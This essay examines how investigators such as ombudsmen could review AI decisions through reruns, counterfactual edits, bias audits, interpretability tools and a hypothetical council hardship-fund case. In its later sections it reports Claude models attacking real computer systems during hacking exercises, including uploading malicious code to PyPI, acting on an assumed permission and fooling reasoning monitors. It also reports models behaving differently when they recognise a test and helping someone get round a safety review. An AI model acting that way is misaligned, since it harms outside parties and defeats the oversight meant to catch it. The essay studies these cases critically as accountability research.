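A model's stated reasoning seems to be more revealing when its answer is wrong. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of a model's reasoning changed its chance of success, and examined whether the text alone shows which steps were important. The text shows this reasonably well when the answer is wrong, but hardly at all when it is right. This is mildly encouraging for people who complain about mistakes, but it helps less with a debatable housing decision, which has no agreed right answer.

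An investigator can safely use the reasoning if he doesn't treat the omission of a factor as good evidence that it had no influence. He can check the income it states against the applicant's payslip. If it counts her surname against her, he has good reason to suspect an irrelevant consideration and can test for it. But if it doesn't mention her surname, he has learned very little, because in all these experiments models often left out influences that had changed their answers.

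### Running the same case again

An investigator with the full record of an AI decision can give the same model the same material again. This comes close to putting the decision-maker back in the position it was in before it decided, which is impossible with a human official. If the answer changes, the original answer was partly a matter of chance.

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an AI agent makes different decisions when it repeats the same medical case. The agent worked through the cases of 16 invented patients ten times each, making decisions on everything from urgency and tests to prescriptions and referral. Two runs of the same case disagreed on a given decision 8.7% of the time on average. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%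 across six models.

All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of 16 patients and six types of decision, so the disagreement was confined to the other 21. A high rerun rate therefore usually means that some cases are close to a coin toss, and an applicant needs to know whether hers is one of them.

The figure for controlled drugs may have arisen because the researchers gave the agent no criteria for that decision. The agent may have interpreted the instruction differently in different runs, like the two civil servants in Lord Gardiner's example of the invalid carriages. If so, the fault lies in the instruction, which a person wrote.

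Operators can reduce the variation by setting the model to choose its most probable output every time. This eliminated differences between runs for three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. Results from a model they reached over the internet still differed in 2.3% of comparisons, and its supplier's records showed 48 different system configurations over 400 requests. Consistency also doesn't make decisions fair, since a system that refused every disabled applicant would pass a rerun test.

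### Changing one irrelevant fact

An investigator can test whether an irrelevant fact influenced a decision by changing only that fact and running the case again. However, the system might have given a different answer even if the fact had stayed the same.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing one detail of a case to see whether a model's answer changes can misleadingly suggest bias. When the researchers changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and reworded a sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The model was sensitive to wording in general, and the experiment gave no good evidence that it was especially sensitive to gender. The same comparison did detect gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

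An invented example shows how the subtraction works. A council uses an AI model to grant or refuse priority housing. Applicants suspect that the model treats people worse if they have complained about the council before, which should be irrelevant. An investigator takes 500 past applications from people who have never complained and runs each one through the model twice unchanged and once with an added sentence about an earlier complaint.

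| Invented figures | Decisions that changed, out of 500 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | 12 | 2.4% |
| Earlier complaint added | 30 | 6.0% |
| Excess | 18 | 3.6 percentage points |

Allowing for chance, the true excess is probably between about 1 and 6 percentage points, so the added sentence appears to matter. A careful investigator would also add a harmless sentence of the same length to another copy, to check that the model was reacting to the complaint rather than just to extra words.

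He should also look at the direction of the changes. Ordinary variation should turn grants into refusals about as often as the reverse. If 24 of the 30 changes were from grant to refusal and only 6 went the other way, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in 700 times.

The excess does not show how many people the fact affects. It could come from 18 applications in which an earlier complaint always reverses the decision, or from 36 in which it reduces a certain grant to a 50% chance. Rerunning the changed versions would distinguish between these possibilities, because decisions on the 36 would vary from run to run.

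A small excess can also hide a real effect. Let p be the chance of refusal in the original version of a case and q the chance in the changed version. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that one run of each will disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

The first term on the right is the average rate at which two runs of the same version give different decisions. The second is the square of the fact's effect. An earlier complaint that raises an applicant's chance of refusal from 50% to 60% therefore adds only one percentage point to the expected disagreement. An investigator who counts changed decisions without checking their direction could easily miss this effect, although one in ten applicants with such a complaint would lose a home because of it.

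### From the system to one complainant

The invented test shows that, on these applications and with these settings, the model responded to a fact it should have ignored. The council would have to explain this, whatever it thought of the individual decisions.

It is much weaker evidence about any one person. Suppose a woman who really had complained before was refused housing, and the model grants it when the investigator removes the complaint from her record. If her case resembles the 500, about 12 of every 30 such changes would have happened anyway, so there is roughly a 40% chance that her complaint had nothing to do with the change in her case. An unchanged answer would not have ruled out an effect either.

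The investigator can learn more by running the applicant's own application many times, with and without the complaint. If the model refuses her in 45 of 50 runs with the complaint and in 5 of 50 without it, she very probably lost the home because of the complaint. If the refusal rates settle at 60% with it and 40% without it, the complaint reduced her chances, but nobody can say that she would otherwise have succeeded. British ombudsmen already have remedies for a lost chance of this kind. Neither result shows that she deserved the home, because that depends on the merits.

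All this assumes that the investigator knows which fact to change. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for that fact. An AI investigator reads an odd response, guesses possible causes, edits the original request and runs each version 30 times. In one case, Google's Gemma model gave a wrong description of what a short piece of computer code did in 26 of 30 runs. When the AI investigator replaced the misleading names "max" and "min" in the code with "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 runs. In another case, a model had helped an employee get round a safety review, and the AI investigator traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

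Each investigation cost about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the written explanations are probably partly wrong, and they treat only the measured effects of the edits as established. An ombudsman could do the same. However, the test requires the original model. If the supplier has withdrawn or altered it, a rerun shows only how its replacement behaves.

### Tests on hiring, lending and medical care

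Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. They made copies of each file that differed only in the name, which suggested the person's race and gender. In a total of 40,726 requests, the models scored the files, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four.

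The researchers made 36 planned comparisons between groups. One or two would normally look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of comparisons, and none remained significant. They also added artificial bias to some rankings to test the method, which reliably detected the larger amounts. They could not rule out smaller biases, particularly in ranking loan applicants and patients.

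They did find that being first on the list helped candidates slightly, by about a tenth of a place. This was at least comparable to any effect of race or gender that they measured. Position on a list is as irrelevant as a surname, but a rejected candidate would be unlikely to think of complaining about it.

In the same study, when the models saw four identical files under different names, they ranked them all equal. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They said this only 2% of the time when the researchers hid the comparison among files of varying quality. A system might therefore treat applicants alike in an obvious test but not in ordinary work, so an investigator would do better to use real files, altered as little as possible.

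Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found something similar in medicine. Their larger experiment compared 24 configurations of 17 models and found no difference by race or sex that remained after statistical correction, although it could rule out bias less tightly for opioid decisions than for pain ratings. But the models differed greatly, with one configuration giving a white male patient the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses and another in 93%. Some of this variation may come from differences in software and request format. Even so, a hospital that picks a model without testing it may unknowingly be deciding how its patients are treated. People choose the model, so an ombudsman can use the usual methods to examine how they chose it.

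### Reading the model's internal states

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Investigators may come to need this research more. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

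A model's internal states can contain information that its output does not. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model was asked whether a conclusion followed from its premises. It always answered yes, so it was right half the time. But a simple program that read the model's internal states could distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones almost perfectly. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that researchers could sometimes read a model's final answer from its internal states before it had written any reasoning. When they altered those states, the answer changed, and the model sometimes invented facts to support the new one. Such reasoning is like a minute that an official writes after making up his mind.

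A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns a model's internal states into sentences. One model describes a state in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers used the tool while training Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model appeared to be reasoning about how its work would be graded, though neither the request nor the output mentioned grading.

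These descriptions often contain false statements. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number by rewarding accurate claims, but a description can still be wrong in ways that nobody can check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a successful reconstruction does not show that the description is accurate, because the words only have to carry enough information to identify the state.

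The tools have also done badly at showing whether the answer would have been different without some fact, which is what matters most to a complainant. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI predict, from the record of a response, whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. They then let it use three tools for reading internal states, including a natural language autoencoder, but none improved its predictions. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the fact and the behaviour, but said that the fact caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that did change it. The main tests used two fairly small models, so the tools might do better on others.

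For now, an internal reading is most useful as a lead. If it suggests that the housing model was attending to an applicant's earlier complaint, the investigator can rerun the case without the complaint. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already uses interpretability this way to work out what drove its models when they attacked real computer systems during security tests.

An outside investigator would also have trouble getting the readings. Anyone can inspect an open-weight model, but only the supplier can see the internal states of a closed one such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra. Unless the law gives the investigator something like Compton's power to call for papers, he would have to rely on the supplier's account of its own product. Rerunning a case requires less cooperation, since he needs only the complete record and access to the same model.

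## Separating fault from disagreement in an AI system's judgment

An investigator may have the full record of an AI decision, rerun it many times, find nothing wrong with how the system reached its answer, and still disagree with that answer. A British ombudsman who found no fault in how an official reached a decision normally could not question its merits. Whether the same bar should apply to a body that investigates AI systems depends on how well the reasons for it hold when no official made the decision.

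### Do the reasons for the bar carry over?

The main reason ministers gave for the bar in 1967 was that Parliament had entrusted the choice to someone else. An elected council that uses a language model to decide applications has chosen to leave certain matters to the model's judgment, although the model itself is unelected. An ombudsman who replaced the model's answers with his own would override the council's choice of how to decide.

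That choice deserves some respect, though less than a decision an official has thought about. In Lord Gardiner's imaginary ministry, which preferred to give invalid carriages to people who could work, somebody had considered that preference and a minister could defend it. A council that buys a model has chosen the decision-maker and perhaps the criteria, but it may never have considered how the model balances savings against illness, and nobody accountable to voters has chosen that balance. An ombudsman who asks about the balance may be raising a question the council has never answered.

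Private companies have an even weaker case for barring ombudsmen from questioning the merits of their decisions, because an insurer does not answer to voters for how its model treats claims. When Parliament created the Financial Ombudsman Service in 2000 to hear complaints against banks and insurers, it told the ombudsmen to decide what was "fair and reasonable", which is a judgment on the merits.

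The argument about workload is stronger for AI than it was for civil servants, because a model can decide more applications in an afternoon than an ombudsman's office could rehear in a year. But a model tends to repeat its faults, so one investigation may help thousands of people who never complained.

Ministers also suggested that a department understands its own work better than an outsider who sees only one complaint. Similarly, an AI system may be better at its task than the person reviewing it.

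### When the reviewer is wrong

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Each had a definite answer, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these, all the disputed answers proved right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026) likewise reports that experts who re-marked leading physics tests found the tests faulty.

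If a reviewer treats every answer that differs from his own as a fault, he will sometimes report a fault when he is the one who is wrong. In physics, someone can eventually discover the mistake, because both sides can check the calculation. But a reviewer who wrongly thinks a family should have received a grant may never learn of his mistake, because no calculation will settle the question.

Two other details from the physics experiment are closer to an ombudsman's work. In one problem, an agent using Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a published paper, although the problem specified different data. A reviewer could spot this by comparing the question with the agent's working, without being able to solve the problem. In two other problems, the researchers found that they had not fully specified the conventions, so they accepted each one the agents had chosen. The merits bar treats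 discretion similarly, because someone who leaves a choice to another person cannot fairly complain when that person makes it.

### How much the instructions leave open

AI companies are leaving their models a good deal of choice. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI explained that models must "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". It reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

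According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms. Two caseworkers could each do both and still reach opposite decisions about the same applicant. An investigator who asked only whether a refusal showed enough care would soon be judging its merits.

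The change is easy to exaggerate. Much of the detailed guidance that OpenAI removed concerned style, and the company still sets firm boundaries within which developers and users direct the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they do not show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. An investigator would most like a written standard in those cases.

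### A procedure for investigators

The procedure below is a proposal for adapting British practice to AI systems. No ombudsman has adopted it as a whole. "Deployer" means the organisation that uses the AI system to make decisions.

| Step | What the investigator does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the discretion | Finds out what the law, the deployer and the supplier left to the system's judgment | The Act's wording on discretion; checking each layer of instructions is new |
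| 2. Look for process faults | Checks the record, reruns the case and changes irrelevant facts | Compton's practice; the reruns are new |
| 3. If there are none, stop | Does not say what he would have decided, unless step 4 or 5 applies | The merits bar |
| 4. Check for an indefensible result | Infers a fault only if no sensible decision-maker could have reached the result | The bad decision extension; using several reviewers who do not know the outcome is new |
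| 5. Check for a pattern | If the system decides all like cases the same way, treats the pattern as a rule and asks the deployer to review it | New, based on the bad rule extension |
| 6. Consider injustice and remedy | Works out what the fault cost the complainant | British practice |

The fifth step departs most from existing practice, because the 1968 committee was thinking of rules that a department had written down or at least knew about. A model can follow a rule that nobody wrote and the deployer has never noticed. Lord Reay worried in 1967 about decisions that came from a quirk in an official's mind. A quirk in a model may affect every applicant rather than only the people whose files reach one official's desk.

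In a hypothetical case that illustrates the steps, a council uses an AI model to decide applications to its hardship fund. The council's policy limits the fund to people below a certain income. For applicants who meet that limit, the model must decide whether a refusal would cause "serious hardship", considering their savings, health and other available help. A woman who looks after her disabled father asks for £350 to replace a broken washing machine. The model refuses, and she complains.

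The income limit is a fixed rule, so if the model had refused her because it misread her payslip, the merits bar would not protect that mistake. But her income is below the limit, and the model refused her because it did not consider her hardship serious. The council left that question to the model's judgment, so the investigator next examines how the model answered it.

### The missing letter

In one version of the case, she had uploaded a nurse's letter explaining that she has to wash her father's bedding every day because of his condition. The log shows that a program passed only the first 20 pages of her documents to the model, and the letter was on page 23.

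This is a process fault, even if the model reasoned without error from the pages it received. The investigator can report it without deciding whether she should have had the money. It resembles the Sachsenhausen case, where officials never obtained the survivors' evidence.

To test the letter's effect, the investigator runs the application through the model 50 times without it and 50 times with it. The model refuses the application in 47 of the runs without the letter and 6 of the runs with it, so the applicant very probably lost the grant because the letter was missing. The council should pay her the £350, plus anything she spent on launderettes in the meantime.

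If the model still refused in 45 of 50 runs with the letter, the investigator should be careful about concluding that the fault made no difference. Reruns predict what the model would have done, but it is better to ask, as in the Balchin case, what a council that considered the matter properly could reasonably have decided. The sensible remedy is a fresh decision by a council officer who has read the letter.

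The council should also look for other applications longer than 20 pages. The log makes this fairly easy.

A system can also miss information because nobody provided it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists records that matter when renewing a prescription, including recent blood tests, blood pressure readings and new diagnoses. It notes that patients may not mention some diagnoses, such as kidney disease or bipolar disorder. A renewal system that relies on what patients report could therefore reason well and still overlook something dangerous. An investigator should ask both what information the system received and what it could easily have obtained.

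### The debatable refusal

In another version, the model receives every page. Its reasoning covers the nurse's letter, but also the woman's £500 in savings and the launderette close to her home. The model refuses her in 49 of 50 runs. When the investigator changes facts that should not matter, the answers change no more than they do when the same case is rerun unaltered.

The investigator would have given the carer the money. He thinks a launderette is little use to someone who cannot leave her father alone, and that £500 is a small reserve for a carer. But the policy required the model to take savings and other help into account, and it did.

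The investigator must still check whether the refusal is so bad that he should infer a hidden fault. He gives the file to three experienced grants officers from other councils, but withholds what happened afterwards to guard against outcome bias. Two would have paid her and one would have refused, but all three agree that a sensible officer could have refused. He therefore reports that he found no fault, and does not add that he would have decided differently.

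If all three officers had found the refusal indefensible, he could ask the council to reconsider it without knowing what had gone wrong, but he should look for the cause first. An ombudsman can only infer what an official was thinking, but an investigator with access to the model can keep changing the application until he finds the fact that produces the refusal.

Reruns also raise a difficulty that the merits bar was not designed for. Suppose the model refuses the woman in 27 of 50 runs, each run takes the right factors into account, and both answers are defensible. On the traditional approach she has no complaint, even though whether she received a washing machine depended on chance. Human decisions may also depend on chance, since an official might have answered differently on another day, but an ombudsman cannot test this by having the official decide the same case afresh 50 times.

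Crossman listed "arbitrariness" as an example of maladministration, and an investigator could reasonably apply the term here. Criticism is best directed at the council, if it never checked whether the model gave the same decision each time it ran the same application. The council could have run each application several times and sent those with mixed results to an officer. This would cost little, and the investigator can recommend it without deciding which answer was right. A person should then decide the woman's application afresh.

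### The refusal of carers

In the third version, the file at first looks like the one in the second. The model read everything, and it refused partly because it counted the father's disability benefits as "other help available" to the household. But the investigator has seen similar wording in two other complaints from carers.

He reruns the model on 200 past applications from people who were not carers, and it grants 120. When he adds a sentence about looking after a disabled relative and leaves each applicant's finances unchanged, it grants 30. When he instead adds an unrelated sentence of the same length, it grants 118.

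In the previous section's invented housing test, an earlier complaint against the council changed the decisions, and it was plainly irrelevant. Caring for a disabled relative is harder to classify, because the council told the model to consider other sources of help, and the relative's benefits might be one. The model has applied that instruction almost as a rule against carers. No single file reveals the rule, because each refusal looks defensible when read alone.

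The investigator asks the council whether it knew about the pattern and would be willing to put it in writing. If the council finds the pattern unacceptable, it should correct the system and reconsider every carer it refused. Or it may reply that carers can apply to a separate, well-funded scheme, and that it is content for the hardship fund to favour other people. If the council has examined the facts and thought properly about the matter, the investigator cannot question the decision further, even if he thinks it is mean. A court might still find that the rule discriminates unlawfully, as one did with the bloodlink criterion for former internees.

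When the investigator asks for a review, people whom voters can remove have to decide a question that nobody had decided before. This may seem a weak response to a pattern that has deprived many people of a grant, but if the council does nothing after learning of the pattern, the investigator can criticise that failure as an ordinary fault.

Organisations sometimes look for such patterns themselves. Discoveries in Health Policy's *United Health Care Undergoes Audit of its Medical Policy Development Process* (2026) describes a review of how the American insurer UnitedHealthcare writes its rules on which treatments to cover. The team responsible checks a monthly report on appeals and overturned decisions for signs that a rule is badly worded, that reviewers are misreading it, or that medical evidence has changed. The insurer commissioned the review, so its praise for this process should be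 read with some caution. The method is sound, though, because several successful appeals about the same rule suggest that the rule should be checked, even if any one of them may reflect a disagreement about one patient.

### Anthropic's assessment of four incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an unusually detailed investigation of its models' judgment. In four incidents, Claude models had broken into real computer systems during exercises meant to test their hacking skills. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to it.

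Anthropic's preliminary report in July described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they believed their targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment, as it now thought it had relied too heavily on the models' accounts of their own beliefs.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. Fifteen outside computers installed the code, and the model used access credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

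Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence the model had received during the incident, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Foreign Office officials had treated the Sachsenhausen evidence in much the same way.

The investigators also reran the incident from just before the model committed to the plan, adding clues that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted against outside systems in about 45% of runs with or without the clues. It gave up its original plan only after receiving a message stating unambiguously that it was connected to a live system on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated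 way to upload the code.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased and its conduct reckless. It also called the model's assessment of the situation "negligent", because the model never systematically tested whether the internet was real, despite plans, such as searching for cryptocurrency, that had little place in such an exercise. These findings concern process, so they would stand even if nobody had installed the malicious code.

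The other incidents show why investigators should look beyond the result. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and wrongly decided that they were a copy of the entire internet. It stopped the attack when it later realised its mistake, but this may have been luck rather than good judgment, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly recognised that its target was a real company. It wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack because it could reach the company's systems and the company had the same name as the fictional target.

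Claude's stated reasoning could also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the incident as simulated. A human investigator might do well to read the log of what a system received and did before its explanation.

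An ombudsman would also have paid more attention to the people involved. Someone misconfigured the exercises, and none of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Those faults do not excuse the models, but a complaints body that examined only a model's reasoning would miss them. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, though it has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate the same incidents.

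The assessment is less useful for debatable decisions. Nobody thinks Mythos 5 was right to upload malicious code, so the investigators didn't have to distinguish bad reasoning from reasoning they merely disagreed with.

### What Utah asks its doctors to check

Debatable decisions are common in medicine, and Utah now lets AI systems make some of them. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physician supervision loosens in three stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

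An earlier pilot, which lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions, shows in more detail what such reviewers look for. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach a pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards. After that they examine between 5% and 10% of renewals each month. In the first two stages they assess four things:

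- whether the renewal was clinically appropriate;
- whether the system took an accurate medication history;
- whether it screened effectively for drug interactions;
- the quality of its symptom assessment and clinical reasoning.

Only the first of these questions is purely about the merits. A physician can answer the middle two largely from the record, and the last is partly about the merits. Keeping the four answers separate would let a regulator distinguish a system that failed to ask about other medicines from one that asked and reached a conclusion the physician disagreed with.

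But under the agreement, the company must also report how often physicians agree with the system's approvals and refusals. That rate falls in the same way whether the system missed an allergy, two good doctors would differ, or the physician was wrong. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the system and a human clinician gave the same leading diagnosis 81% of the time. Experts reviewed the cases where the two differed and judged the system's performance superior in 36.1% of them. A regulator that counted every difference as the system's error would have been wrong in at least a third of those cases.

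Reviewers could avoid much of this by asking whether a careful doctor could have renewed the prescription, and reporting separately whether they would have renewed it themselves. Utah's authorities already use a standard like the first question when they argue about the pilot as a whole. According to Hooper Lundy, a law firm, the state's Medical Licensing Board said it was best placed to judge whether renewals met the "standard of care". The AI office refused to suspend the pilot and replied that the system was operating safely at that standard. The standard of care normally allows more than one acceptable decision, as does the published clinical standard that England's health ombudsman adopted after losing in court.

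Patients can also complain to the AI office, and the company must tell them this before dealing with their request. The office therefore already does part of the job of an AI accountability body. If a patient complains that the system refused her a renewal, the logs the company has promised to keep of every decision point should help the office establish whether the system missed something. The office would still need to decide what to do if the system had missed nothing.

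### Official guidance and the right to contest

Advice from two Australian ombudsmen to public bodies on automated decisions is relevant to the first step of the procedure. In a 2021 report, *The new machinery of government*, the New South Wales Ombudsman described how the state's debt agency automated orders that took money from people's bank accounts. Lawyers advised the ombudsman's office that the law gave the discretion to a person, who could not simply leave it to a machine. In a guide to automated decision-making, the Commonwealth Ombudsman similarly warns agencies not to let a system restrict an official's legal discretion, and advises them to record how the system reached each decision.

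In the hardship grant example, an investigator should therefore check whether the council was allowed to leave the decision to a model. If it was not, the council was at fault in every version of the case, including the one where the refusal is debatable. But where the law is unclear, the investigator should be careful not to assume that the council had or lacked that power. The local ombudsman in *Piffs Elm* assumed that a disputed power existed and then tried to withdraw his report.

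European law gives some people a way to challenge the merits of an automated decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. When an organisation relies on a contract or a person's consent to make such a decision, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. If a statute authorises the decision, as often happens with public bodies, it must contain suitable safeguards. European data protection regulators have advised that the human reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data. The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits more automated decisions but keeps the rights to make representations, obtain human intervention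 and contest the decision.

These rights resemble the appeals on the merits that Sir John Whyatt proposed in 1961. The woman in the debatable version of the case could ask a council officer to look at her application afresh, and the officer could pay her merely because he disagreed with the model. Whyatt wanted an independent tribunal to hear such appeals, but this officer works for the council that chose the model. He may also be reluctant to overrule a system that the council bought to save his time.

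The right to an explanation may also help investigators. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person is entitled to know how an automated system actually used her data. It suggested that an organisation might explain how far different data would have changed the result. Reruns like those in the hardship case can supply that information. The EU's AI Act also provides for explanations of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions.

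The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed in 2023 that the government consider creating an "AI ombudsman" to support people harmed by AI. Such a body could reasonably adopt a merits bar if complainants could take disagreements elsewhere. Otherwise, the bar would recreate the gap that angered MPs in 1967.

### Is the process too opaque to review?

Some people will object that this requires examining a process nobody understands, since neither a model's stated reasoning nor readings of its internal states are reliable. On this view, an investigator should either judge the answer or leave it alone.

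The objection doesn't account for how much of the process lies outside the model. In the hardship case, a program lost the letter before the model could read it. Ombudsmen have never been able to see inside an official's mind, and an investigator doesn't need to see inside the model to discover the pattern against carers. The investigator can find it by changing the applications and comparing the answers.

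The objection is much stronger when the evidence is gone. If the council kept no log and the supplier has withdrawn the model, the investigator cannot tell the case of the missing letter from that of the debatable refusal. He can criticise the failure to keep a record but, as in *Rapp*, an organisation could still benefit from its own poor records. To prevent this, an AI accountability body could require a person to make the decision again whenever a deployer cannot show how its system reached it. The body would not have to assume that the original answer was wrong, and deployers would have a good reason to keep records.

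### Are results enough?

Another objection is that investigators need not examine how decisions were made when they can measure results across thousands of cases. Ombudsmen examined files because they could not see how an official's decisions turned out overall. If a prescribing system harms fewer patients than doctors do, its reasoning may seem irrelevant.

This is a good argument for monitoring systems as a whole. Large-scale testing exposed the pattern against carers, which no single file could have revealed, and repeated runs showed that the research model's decision to stop its attack was probably luck. Results are also less misleading across many cases than in a single case, where a bad outcome may be chance.

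Measuring an AI system's judgment requires agreement on what counts as a good result. Patients, doctors and companies all want fewer dangerous drug interactions, but they would find it much harder to agree on the right number of hardship grants for carers. A council could measure how often the system's decisions match its officers', but this would only show how far the system shares their preferences, including any unfair ones.

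A good overall score can also hide bad reasoning. In Doctronic's study, the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of consultations, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. So in at least 18% of consultations, they agreed on the treatment but disagreed on the most likely diagnosis. That may be harmless when the same treatment suits both conditions, but it could matter a great deal to another patient for whom the two diagnoses lead to different treatments.

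A good average does not answer an individual complaint either. Fortune (2026) reported that John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, objected that even a small error rate can mean real harm at scale. If a system made a serious mistake in 0.8% of a million renewals, 8,000 patients would be affected. Telling one of them that the other 992,000 were well served does not explain why the system overlooked her kidney disease, or help to decide what the company owes her. Nolla's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company to use its terms of service to exclude liability for harm from the AI's outputs, so she may have a legal claim, but she would still need somebody to find out what happened in her case.
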